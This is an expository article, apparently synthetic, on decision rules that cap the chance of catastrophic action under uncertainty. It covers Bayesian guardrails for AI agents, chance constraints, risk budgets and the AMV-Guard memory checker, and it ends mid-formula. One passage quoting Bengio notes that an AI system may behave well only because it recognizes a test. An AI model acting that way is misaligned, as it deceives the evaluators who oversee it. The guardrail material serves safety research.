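# Decision rules that limit the chance of a catastrophic action when harm is uncertain

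## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Decision rules that limit the chance of a catastrophic action are meant for an agent, whether a person, an institution or a machine, that must act before it knows which of its options would do irreversible harm. The subject draws on decision theory and statistics, and much of the recent work comes from research on the safety of artificial intelligence, where a program may take thousands of actions without a person approving each one. Some rules cap the estimated probability of harm. Others have the agent plan for the worst case, stay close to a policy that people already trust, or leave the decision to a person. Most rely on the agent's own probabilities, so the actual chance of harm can exceed the intended limit if those probabilities are wrong.

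The controller of a chemical reactor can run the next batch at the present temperature, which has a long safe record, or at a higher one, which would probably raise the yield but might rupture the vessel. Withholding the riskier action is called abstention, and the option the agent falls back on when it abstains, here the present temperature, is called the default. Always abstaining would give up every gain in yield, but the controller can't rely on learning from a rupture, because there would be no later batch to run.

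### Why irreversible harm defeats trial and error

Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees effectively try every possible behaviour and keep what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this is sound only if every mistake is recoverable. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle to a disaster for a whole society.

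The usual measure of an agent's performance is regret, the gap between what the agent achieves and what a good reference policy would have achieved. The usual guarantee is that average regret per step shrinks to zero as the number of steps T grows, but this can hold even as the chance of catastrophe approaches 1. Suppose an agent runs a 1/√T risk of catastrophe at each step. For T = 10,000, the risk is 1 percent per step, and the chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the per-step chances of avoiding catastrophe, each conditional on no earlier catastrophe, which by the chain rule of probability gives the chance of never having one. They also note that an agent observes only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was, so a safe record may be partly luck.

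Learning theory has mostly avoided the difficulty by making assumptions that rule it out. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that the standard model compares the agent and the optimal policy on the same states, so a bad choice cannot leave the agent in a worse position than the optimal policy. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, often assumes an "ergodic" environment, where a suitable policy can reach every state from every other.

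*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without that assumption. It studies agents whose expected future reward approaches the best attainable, whatever computable environment they are in. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because some environment might reward whatever it has neglected. The paper proves that if the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so either it occurs or the agent loses the capacity to bring it about, which the paper counts as incapacitation for an advanced agent in the real world. The agent can still meet the definition of optimality afterwards, because the definition compares it with the best policy from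 its current position, and from inside a trap the best policy does just as badly. The theorem implies that such agents cannot make exploration safe by exploring enough, but it gives no rate at which a practical system would fail, because it concerns the limit of infinite time and agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance.

### Theories, credences and the harm event

If the controller may not find out by trying, it has to judge the higher temperature beforehand, and for that it needs hypotheses about the vessel. A *theory* is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. The *true theory* is the one that generates the data. A *credence* is the probability an agent assigns to a claim, given what it has observed. The agent's credences over theories before it sees the data are its *prior*, and its credences afterwards are its *posterior*. Bayes' rule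 connects them. For a theory τ and data D,

P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) × P(D | τ′),

where the sum runs over all the theories the agent considers. A theory gains credence to the extent that it made the data more probable than its competitors did. A theory with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data. The rule is a case of conditionalization, which in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* requires an agent that learns E, and nothing else, to adopt as its new probability for any statement its earlier probability for that statement given E.

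The *harm event*, H, is the harm to be avoided, which people define as an event that either happens or doesn't. For the reactor it might be "the vessel ruptures during this batch". *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) requires only that H equal 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if not, and that each theory give H a probability for each action in each context. This keeps the mathematics short and leaves the definition of harm open, but it ignores severity. If people define H as "someone is injured", a burnt hand and an explosion that levels the district count as the same event. To treat them differently, people have to define a second, more serious event with its own limit.

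### What formal definitions of harm add

Choosing H can be difficult because outcomes alone may not show whether an action caused harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. If H is "the patient dies", its probability is 0.20 for both treatments. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it. If H is "the patient dies and would have lived untreated", its probability is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.10 for treatment 2.

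Their general definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, and counts only the shortfalls:

harm = E[max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome))].

U is the utility to the person affected, and the expectation is taken over what would have happened under the default, given what did happen. Computing this expectation requires a causal model because outcome statistics alone are not enough. A causal model represents how each variable responds when someone intervenes on another.

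In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to measuring harm against a default action. If a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the illness, there is no harm under the rule of Richens and colleagues, because the doctor took the default action. Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being the person could expect. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and some alternative to the event would have led to a better one. "Causes" has a technical sense here that lets the analyst hold other facts at their actual values. For example, if a drone bombs a refugee camp moments before rebels would have killed everyone in it, the bombing is a harm under the causal definition, but not under a plain comparison of outcomes, because the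 refugees would have died either way.

Whether an action counts as harm then depends largely on the default. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed if the default includes the tip, as it plausibly does in the United States, and is not harmed where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as a merit, because it shows where people disagree. If a machine has to check its actions as it runs, people must choose the default before it starts. The companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), uses the same contrastive notion of cause ("this rather than that") to analyze amounts of harm. Once people have settled on a definition, "this action harms someone in the chosen sense" is a yes-or-no event and can serve as H.

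### Three theories and one action

Suppose the controller has three theories about the vessel. Under T1 it is sound, under T2 the seals are worn, and under T3 the wall is cracked. After inspection, the posterior probabilities are 0.90 for T1, 0.09 for T2 and 0.01 for T3. (If the priors were equal, the inspection data were ten times as probable under T1 as under T2, and ninety times as probable under T1 as under T3.) The action is to run one batch at the higher temperature.

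| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm from the action | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, sound vessel | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| T2, worn seals | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| T3, cracked wall | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.0060 |
| Posterior average | | | 0.0087 |

The *posterior average* is the probability of harm averaged over all the theories, each weighted by its posterior. Here it is 0.0087, and the theory with a posterior of 0.01 accounts for more than two thirds of it.

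A *guardrail* is a procedure that checks a proposed action before the agent takes it and blocks the action if its estimated harm is too high. The *harm cap*, C, is the highest estimate at which the guardrail allows the action. A guardrail that uses the posterior average with C = 0.01 lets the hot batch run. If T3 is true, the real risk is 0.60, about 69 times the estimate. The controller has made no error in arithmetic or updating. Its estimate is low because it gave the crack a credence of only 1 percent.

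Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem with a committee whose members hold rival theories, one of which is correct. If the committee averages its forecasts, the other members can outweigh the one who is right. They propose relying instead on whichever theory predicts the greatest risk of harm among those still plausible, though this blocks some useful actions.

### Four bounds that are easy to confuse

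The claim "the risk is at most 1 percent" is ambiguous in two ways. It may refer to the agent's next action or to everything the agent will ever do. The 1 percent may also be either the agent's credence or the probability under the true theory.

For one action, by the controller's credences, the risk is 0.0087.

By its credences, the risk of at least one rupture over a lifetime of 25 hot batches is about 0.068, if ruptures in different batches are independent once the theory is fixed. This is the average of the risks under each theory (0.025, 0.397 and very nearly 1), weighted by the posteriors. Compounding the single-batch risk of 0.0087 over 25 batches would give 0.20, which is too high because the batches share one vessel. A first batch without a rupture is evidence against the crack and cuts the credence in T3 from 0.01 to 0.004.

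The actual risk of one action is 0.001, 0.02 or 0.60, depending on which theory is true. If the wall is cracked, a rupture is almost certain over 25 batches.

The easier mistake is to treat a limit on the risk of each action as a limit on the risk over a lifetime, and knowing the true probabilities of harm does not prevent it. In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and any reward above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the run. One guardrail was given the probability of harm under the true theory, but with C = 0.1 its agent still died often. If every action carries a risk of exactly 0.1, the chance of dying within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the true probability of harm that holds with high probability at all time steps at once, but it too limits the risk of each action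 separately. Capping the risk of each of n actions at ε/n keeps the total risk to at most ε, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their chances. For 25 batches and a total of 0.05, the cap is 0.002. With that cap, a guardrail that uses the posterior average would refuse the hot batch whether or not the vessel was sound.

The gap between credence and the world is harder to close. One proposal is to require *calibration*. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, of the events to which he gives a probability of 30 percent, the long-run proportion that occurs is 30 percent. Suppose the controllers of 10,000 plants all hold the posteriors in the table, and those posteriors match the facts: 9,000 vessels are sound, 900 have worn seals and 100 have cracks. If each plant runs one hot batch, the expected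 number of ruptures is 9 + 18 + 60 = 87, or 0.87 percent, exactly as forecast. Yet 60 of those 87 ruptures are expected among the 100 cracked vessels, where every controller had put the risk below 1 percent. A forecaster can therefore be calibrated over a class of forecasts and still be badly wrong about an identifiable part of it.

### World model, specification and verifier

Recent work often places these rules in a three-part framework for AI systems, proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, and it may be a distribution over several models. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks a policy or an action against the specification, relative to the world model, and returns a proof or a bound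 on the probability of a violation. Bengio and colleagues describe their own scheme in these terms. The theories and their posteriors are the world model, H is the specification, and the guardrail acts as the verifier when it compares estimated harm with C. For the specification, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* starts from a simplified form of the causal definition of harm, and calls applying it in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

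A guarantee "relative to the world model" depends on the model being accurate, so the distinction between credence and world applies here too. One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, that a world model at least makes them explicit, and that the verifier can account for uncertainty about the model. In their simple example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 0.37, and ε must itself be estimated.

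## Weighing expected losses or capping the probability of harm

Once the reactor controller has a posterior average of 0.0087, he still needs a rule that turns it into a decision. Let g be what an action gains over the default if it proves harmless, and L what it loses if it proves harmful. If p is the estimated probability of harm, the action is worth (1 − p)g − pL on average, and expected utility theory recommends it only if this is positive:

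(1 − p)g > pL, or p < g/(g + L).

With g = 1 and L = 999, the threshold is 0.001. Equivalently, the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), must be below g/L, so people can also set the limit on the logarithm of the odds. The hot batch passes only if the controller sets the loss from a rupture at less than about 114 times the gain from the extra yield.

*Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (Gimenez, Keller and Milleret, 2026) sets out the general recipe for ecologists, which is to average each action's utility over the posterior and take the action with the highest average. Its introductory example is a computer that is in poor condition with probability 0.6. A working computer is worth €30, and a repair costs €10 and always succeeds. Repairing is therefore worth €20 in either condition, while doing nothing is worth 0.4 × 30 = €12 on average. If repair is the default, doing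 nothing gains €10 when the computer is in good condition and loses €20 when it is in poor condition. Doing nothing is therefore better only if the probability of poor condition is below 10/30, and 0.6 is well above that.

For a given g and L, only the average p matters, so a risk that every theory agrees on counts the same as one that comes mostly from a single improbable theory, like the cracked wall in the reactor example.

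### When the loss is misjudged or has no upper limit

When L is much larger than g, the threshold is roughly g/L, so a tenfold error in L produces a tenfold error in the threshold. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.0005, and someone estimates the loss at 999 when it is really 9,999. The action seems to be worth about +0.5, but is worth about −4.

As L grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero and the rule forbids any action with some chance of causing the harm. If the default also has some chance of causing it, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, and the rule can't rank them.

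Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ordinary statistical learning can lead to this. His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Y is the growth in consumption between them, on a logarithmic scale and net of climate damage. Nobody knows the spread of Y, so an observer must estimate it from n past observations and a prior. The value of an extra unit of future consumption is proportional to e^(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk, so it rises as consumption falls.

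If Y followed a normal distribution with a known spread, collapses would be so improbable that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption would be finite. But if the observer must estimate the spread, the forecast for Y becomes a Student-t distribution, which has a "fat" tail, meaning that the probability of a collapse of size |Y| shrinks only like a power of |Y|. The value of an extra unit grows exponentially in |Y|, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expectation is infinite for any finite number of observations n.

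Weitzman makes the figure finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. He derives this floor from how much people would give up to reduce the risk of death or, in this case, of the end of civilisation. With η = 2, the floor is about 1 percent of present consumption if survival is valued at 100 times consumption per head, and about 0.1 percent if it is valued at 1,000 times. His "dismal theorem" is that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as the value placed on survival does. Any other way of removing the infinity leaves a large number that depends on the analyst's choices, such as where to cut off the tail.

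In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) replied that a fat tail does not by itself make the expected loss infinite. If the probability density of a low consumption level c falls like c^k, and utility behaves like −c^(1−α), expected utility is finite whenever k is greater than α − 2. It is finite for α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but not for α = 3.5 and k = 1. The theorem also requires the value of consumption to become infinite as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic, because a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). He adds that the theorem includes no policies. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they would not affect which policy is best, however bad they were.

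In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) shows that the policy problem can be repaired if spending on abatement thins the tail of the temperature distribution. If the density of a warming of T degrees falls like T^(−m), and consumption falls like T^(−γ), expected welfare is finite only if m > 1 + γ(η − 1). With m = 2 and γ = 2, the value of γ used in a standard climate model, η has to be below 1.5, but Weitzman considers η = 2 plausible. At these values, if abatement can't raise m, expected welfare diverges under every policy.

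Millner accepts the objection to the utility function, since other reasonable functions give finite answers. But he shows that society's total utility can be unbounded below even when each individual's utility is bounded. The size of L is therefore partly an ethical question about how a society should value catastrophes, which more climate data would not settle.

Expected losses can also become infinite because of how a decision-maker uses estimates. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, study a policy-maker who sets instruments such as interest rates to hit several targets and has only noisy estimates of their effects. Policy-makers commonly treat such estimates as exact. They then intervene enormously when an estimated effect is near zero, and the expected loss can be infinite. A dampened rule, which intervenes less when the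 estimates are noisier, keeps the expected loss bounded. With one instrument, the rule's worst-case expected loss is at most 10.4 percent above the lowest that any rule can achieve.

### A fixed cap and a measure that counts severity

A harm cap lets people set a limit without putting a number on the catastrophe. Charnes and Cooper gave the idea its mathematical form in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). The decision-maker looks for the best expected result among the options that satisfy some condition with at least a stated probability. For a harm event H, the rule is:

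maximise expected gain, subject to P(H | action) ≤ C.

Held, Kriegler and colleagues apply a constraint of this kind to global warming in *Efficient climate policies under technology and climate uncertainty*. They look for the investments in fossil and renewable energy that maximise welfare within a probabilistic limit on the rise in temperature.

For a single action with known g and L, the cap and the expected-utility rule agree if C = g/(g + L). They diverge when gains or losses vary between actions. With C = 0.01, the cap rules out an action with a harm probability of 0.011 however much good it would do. Below the cap, a lower probability of harm makes no difference, so an action with a gain of 1.01 and a harm probability of 0.0099 ranks above one with a gain of 1.00 and a harm probability of 0.0001.

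Unlike a cap on a yes-or-no event, *conditional value at risk* counts severity, because it is the average loss over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5 percent. In general, for the worst share s of outcomes,

CVaR = min over z of { z + E[max(0, loss − z)] / s }.

Suppose one action has a 1 percent chance of a burnt hand, with a loss of 10, and another has a 1 percent chance of an explosion, with a loss of 10,000. A cap of 0.01 on the probability of harm allows both. Conditional value at risk, here the average loss over the worst 5 percent of outcomes, is 0.01 × 10 / 0.05 = 2 for the first action and 2,000 for the second, so a limit of 100 would allow only the first. That limit also implies a chance constraint, because it keeps the probability of a loss above 100 to at most 5 percent. But like expected loss, conditional value at risk requires estimates of severity, and it is infinite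 if a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite.

### When a cap makes information look worthless

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found that information can have a negative value in a chance-constrained problem, and that perfect information can be worth less than a partial sample. A simple case shows how this can happen. A machine has a 4 percent chance of a defective valve. Running it is certain to cause harm if the valve is defective and causes none otherwise. A run produces goods worth 1 either way, and the probability of harm is capped at 5 percent.

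Without an inspection, the probability of harm is 0.04, so the cap allows the run and the expected output is 1. A perfect inspection finds the defect in 4 percent of cases, and the cap then forbids the run, so expected output falls to 0.96. An inspection that catches half of the defects stops 2 percent of runs, which gives 0.98. Measured by expected output, the partial inspection is worth −0.02 and the perfect one −0.04.

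The perfect inspection also removes all the harm, but the objective counts only output. Harm enters only through the constraint, so once the estimated probability of harm is under the cap, lowering it further doesn't improve the objective. An agent that chooses its own inspections therefore has a reason not to inspect. Maximizing expected utility avoids this problem. If the harm subtracts 20 from utility, running without an inspection is worth 1 − 0.04 × 20 = 0.2, and the perfect inspection raises this to 0.96.

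Charnes and Cooper (1975) distanced themselves from the argument in their reply. They attributed the "basic" model to Blau and described the dilemma as something he believed followed from it. Morris and Thompson (1981) took the objection further. They compared chance constraints with models in which the decision-maker can take corrective action later, at a cost, and concluded that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". In 1985, Jagannathan tried to remove the anomaly by adding a utility function. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, answered that this produces a different problem, so the absence of the anomaly there doesn't refute Blau's example. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to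 explain the value of information within a chance-constrained model.

LaValle's point leaves people free to prefer the different problem. One version replaces the cap with a price on the probability of harm, and Gimenez and colleagues use this form to decide how many wolves the French authorities could allow people to shoot. Their rule for removing a wolves is

U(a) = (b − c)a − α × P(population falls below a critical size),

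where b and c are the benefit and cost per wolf removed. With α = 100, a 0.5 probability of falling below the critical size costs 50 units. This is an expected-utility rule with a fixed loss of α if the population falls too low, so free information can't make the decision-maker worse off by his own estimates. But people again have to choose a loss, and the rule adds no penalty for falling far below the critical size rather than just below it.

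### Budgeting risk over a lifetime

A cap of 0.1 on the probability of harm at each of 25 steps still permits a lifetime risk of about 0.93, so the caps must add up to no more than a lifetime budget, ε.

Equal caps of ε/T work only if the agent knows the number of steps, T, in advance. If it doesn't, it can allow

C(t) = 6ε / (π²t²)

at step t. The sum of 1/t² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6, so these caps add up to exactly ε over an unlimited lifetime.

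| Step | Equal shares, T = 25 | Declining shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0304 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0076 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.00030 |
| 25 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

The table uses ε = 0.05. The declining schedule allocates about 94 percent of the budget to the first ten steps. If every useful action carries a risk of at least 0.0001, the agent can do nothing useful from step 18 on. Other schedules can only delay this, because caps with a finite total over an unlimited lifetime have to shrink towards zero.

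An agent can waste less of the budget by subtracting the estimated risk of only the actions it takes and stopping when nothing is left. Abstaining then uses none of the budget, and low-risk early actions leave more for later. Like the fixed schedules, this limits the actual total risk only if the estimates are accurate. If the true risk is ten times the estimate at every step, a budget of 0.05 permits a lifetime risk of up to 0.5.

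### Waiting before an irreversible choice

So far the choice has been between acting and abstaining, but an agent may also be able to wait. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showed why waiting matters when an action is irreversible. An agent that acts now gives up the chance to use what it would have learned later, and a comparison of expected gains and losses today leaves out the value of that chance.

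Suppose a project yields a gain of 1 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 5 with probability 0.1. Acting now is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the agent can wait one period and learn whether the project is good, it will go ahead only if it is. With a discount factor of 0.9 for the delay, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The threshold g/(g + L) still permits acting now, because the harm probability of 0.1 is well below 1/6.

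The threshold needs to change because the alternative is no longer zero. If d is the discount factor and waiting reveals the truth, acting now is better only if

(1 − p)g − pL > d(1 − p)g, or p < (1 − d)g / ((1 − d)g + L).

This is the original threshold with g replaced by (1 − d)g, the part of the gain that would be lost by delaying. For this project, the threshold falls from 0.167 to about 0.02.

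Without new information, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is less than acting now. If the agent learns the truth with probability r, and otherwise goes ahead after the delay, waiting is better whenever r is above about 0.09. These figures hold only if nothing gets worse in the meantime, which would not be true for a patient whose disease is progressing.

### An expected-loss limit and a harm cap together

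The same trade-off arises in software agents that store facts between sessions and act on them later. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. It may be good enough for routine printed documents, but the agent should confirm it before sending something valuable. Their system, AMV-Guard, checks the facts on which a proposed action relies. It lets the action go ahead only if

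expected loss ≤ min(δ, κ) and P(loss > δ) ≤ C.

Here δ is a limit on the loss, κ is the cost of abstaining, and C is a harm cap. Before deciding whether to act or abstain, the system compares the cost of each available check with how much the check would improve the decision. Wang and colleagues prove that a check has no value if it can't change the decision, because new information doesn't, on average, change the expected loss of a fixed action.

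They also show that higher stakes do not always justify more checking. Suppose the two limits do not apply, the address has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, abstaining costs 1, and a check costs 0.05 and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. If a wrong delivery costs less than about 2.6, the agent should ship without checking. Between 2.6 and 77, it should check first. Above 77, it should abstain without checking, because even a confirmed address has a 1.2 percent chance of being wrong.

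Restoring the harm cap can bring back Blau's anomaly. The result of a check may raise the probability of harm above C, so that the agent must abstain. If abstaining then leads to a greater loss than the expected loss from going ahead, that result lowers the value of the check.

Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use software tools. The main test had 640 cases, which they ran with three random seeds. The comparisons included a static version of AMV-Guard that doesn't adapt its choice of checks to earlier results.

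| Method | Harmful actions | Mean checking cost | Cases in which the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% |
| Static version | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% |

AMV-Guard let through every safe action, and its checking cost was 33.9 percent lower than the static version's. It allowed no harmful actions in 600 cases, but Wang and colleagues had excluded another 40 in which the agent proposed the wrong action to begin with. With those included, 7.03 percent of runs caused harm, slightly more than the static version's 6.82 percent. Even if the 600 cases were independent, the true rate of harmful actions in such cases could be as high as about 0.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

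In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the memory fixed and changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8 percent of the medium-loss cases and 62.8 percent of the high-loss cases. In the high-loss cases, it let through no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through 64.2 percent of the time.

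Results were weaker in AppWorld, a second simulated environment, where Wang and colleagues transferred only the core of the decision rule and recalibrated it. In 7.89 percent of cases, the run ended in a harmful action that the gate had approved, compared with 8.42 percent for the static version and 18.95 percent for always proceeding. Checking used 21.3 percent fewer resources than in the static version, but the agent completed only 28 percent of its tasks, compared with 30.5 percent under the static version.

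Both limits apply to the system's own estimates. Before calibration, the confidence attached to the memories differed from their accuracy by 32 percentage points on average, and calibration reduced the gap to about 8. The estimates also cover only the facts the system has identified as relevant. If it doesn't detect that an action depends on a stored address, it neither checks the address nor counts the risk that the address is wrong.

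## Checking every plausible theory before acting

Suppose the committee that Bengio and colleagues describe has 100 members, whose theories fit the data equally well. The member who is right puts the probability of harm at 0.60, and the other 99 put it at 0.001. The average is about 0.007, so a harm cap of 0.01 would allow the action. If the committee uses its highest forecast instead, it can't underestimate the risk, because the correct forecast is among the 100.

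For almost any action, someone can invent a theory under which it would be disastrous, so a guardrail that acted on every such theory would block almost everything. In practice, some theories fit the data much better than others. Bengio and colleagues (2025) therefore ask which theories a guardrail for an AI system can ignore without ignoring the true one. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls tests before release "spot checks", since conditions may differ in use and a system may behave well only because it recognizes a test. He would rather estimate the risk of each action when the system proposes it.

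### When the observations are independent

The simpler result covers observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution, such as repeated scans of the reactor vessel with unrelated measurement errors. It assumes that the theories can be listed one by one, that no two of them give the same probabilities to all observations, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. A 1949 theorem by Doob then implies that the posterior of the true theory tends to 1, so from some number of observations N onwards it stays higher than the posterior of any rival.

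For each proposed action, the guardrail multiplies every theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the highest product. Its estimate is the probability of harm under that one theory. Write h(τ) for the probability of harm under theory τ, τ* for the true theory, and τ̃ for the theory with the highest product. After N observations,

P(τ* | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) × h(τ*).

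The first inequality holds because the true theory now has the highest posterior, and the second because τ̃ has the highest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the estimate is at least as high as the true risk. This is Proposition 3.3 of the final version.

The same N works for every action, but the theorem gives no value for N, and the controller cannot check whether N has passed. Before then, the estimate can be too low. In the reactor example, the cracked wall has the highest product, 0.0060, so the estimate is 0.60. If its posterior were 0.002 instead of 0.01, its product would be 0.0012, less than the 0.0018 for worn seals. The estimate would then be 0.02 even if the wall were cracked.

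The true theory gains on a rival faster when their predictions differ more. On average, each observation raises the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's posterior to the rival's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the rival from the truth. Suppose a scan shows an anomaly with probability 0.3 if the vessel's wall is cracked and 0.1 if it is sound. If the wall is cracked, each scan adds 0.154 on average. If the crack theory starts with a posterior of 0.01 and the sound theory with 0.90, the log ratio starts at −4.5, so the two posteriors become equal after about 29 scans with average results.

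If a crack doesn't affect scans at the present temperature, no number of scans can show whether it exists. The requirement that all theories make different predictions excludes this case. But such cases arise naturally when harm is irreversible, because the observation that would distinguish two theories may be the accident itself.

### Why the true theory is unlikely to lose its weight

An agent that chooses its own actions doesn't collect independent data, because its observations depend on its actions, which depend on what it has already observed. The posterior probability of the true theory is therefore not guaranteed to approach 1, but Bengio and colleagues show that it is still unlikely to fall far below its prior.

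Let p be the present posterior of the true theory. The next observation, z, has probability q(z) under the true theory and m(z) under the posterior average of all the theories. By Bayes' rule, the new posterior is p × q(z)/m(z). The proof follows the inverse of the posterior, W = 1/p, which changes to W × m(z)/q(z). Because the true theory generates z, the expected value of the new W is

Σ q(z) × W × m(z)/q(z) = W × Σ m(z) ≤ W.

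The sum includes only the observations that are possible under the true theory, so the values of m(z) add up to at most 1. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value.

Suppose a scan of the reactor shows an anomaly with probability 0.1 if the vessel is sound, 0.2 if the seals are worn and 0.3 if the wall is cracked, and that the wall is in fact cracked. The credence in the crack is 0.01, so W is 100. The posterior average probability of an anomaly is 0.111. If the scan shows one, the credence rises to 0.027 and W falls to 37. Otherwise the credence falls to 0.0079 and W rises to 127. Since the true probability of an anomaly is 0.3, the expected value of W is 0.3 × 37 + 0.7 × 127, which is exactly 100.

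The true theory often loses weight, as it does here with probability 0.7, but it seldom loses a lot. By Ville's inequality (1939), a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at W₀ has a probability of at most W₀/λ of ever reaching λ. Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating W as the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. An investor could buy at W₀ and sell if the price ever reached λ. The average proceeds would be at least λ times the probability of reaching λ, and they can't exceed W₀ because the investor can't expect a profit.

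Here W₀ is 1 divided by the prior of the true theory. Setting λ to 1/(δ × prior) gives the central result, Proposition 4.2:

with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × its prior.

With a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95 percent probability that the posterior of the true theory never falls below 0.0005, however long the agent runs.

Without further assumptions, the bound can hardly be improved. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories that differ only on the first observation, which is a 1 with probability δ under the true theory and with certainty under its rival. Both theories treat every later observation as a fair coin flip. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there is a 5 percent chance that the first observation is a 1 and the true theory's posterior drops to 0.000505. It then stays there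 forever, because both theories give later observations the same probabilities.

The method is older than its use for guardrails. According to *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025), Robbins used likelihood ratios in 1970 to build sets of parameter values that, with a chosen probability, contain the true value at every time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda applied a similar argument to an agent that learns by imitation, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). They proved that the demonstrator's real policy stays among the agent's leading candidates with probability at least 1 − α/(the agent's prior probability for that policy), where α determines how many candidates the agent keeps.

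### Which theories the guardrail consults

Bengio and colleagues adapt that theorem to harm. The guardrail ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest. It keeps a theory if

its posterior ≥ α × (the sum of its own posterior and those of all the theories ranked above it).

The theories that pass form the *plausible set*, and the guardrail's estimate is the highest probability of harm under any of them. A smaller α admits more theories. The top-ranked theory always passes, and if a theory passes, so does every theory ranked above it.

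The sum in the condition can't exceed 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ × its prior, so the theory always stays in the set if α is below that level (Proposition 4.4). For a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005. While the true theory is in the set, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is at least the true probability (Proposition 4.5).

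The plausible set is always finite, even if the list of theories is infinite, but it can be large. With α = 0.0005 and a leading theory whose posterior is 0.1, the set can contain up to about 4,600 theories.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't need the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

h(τ*) ≤ max of P(τ | D) × h(τ) / (δ × prior of τ*),

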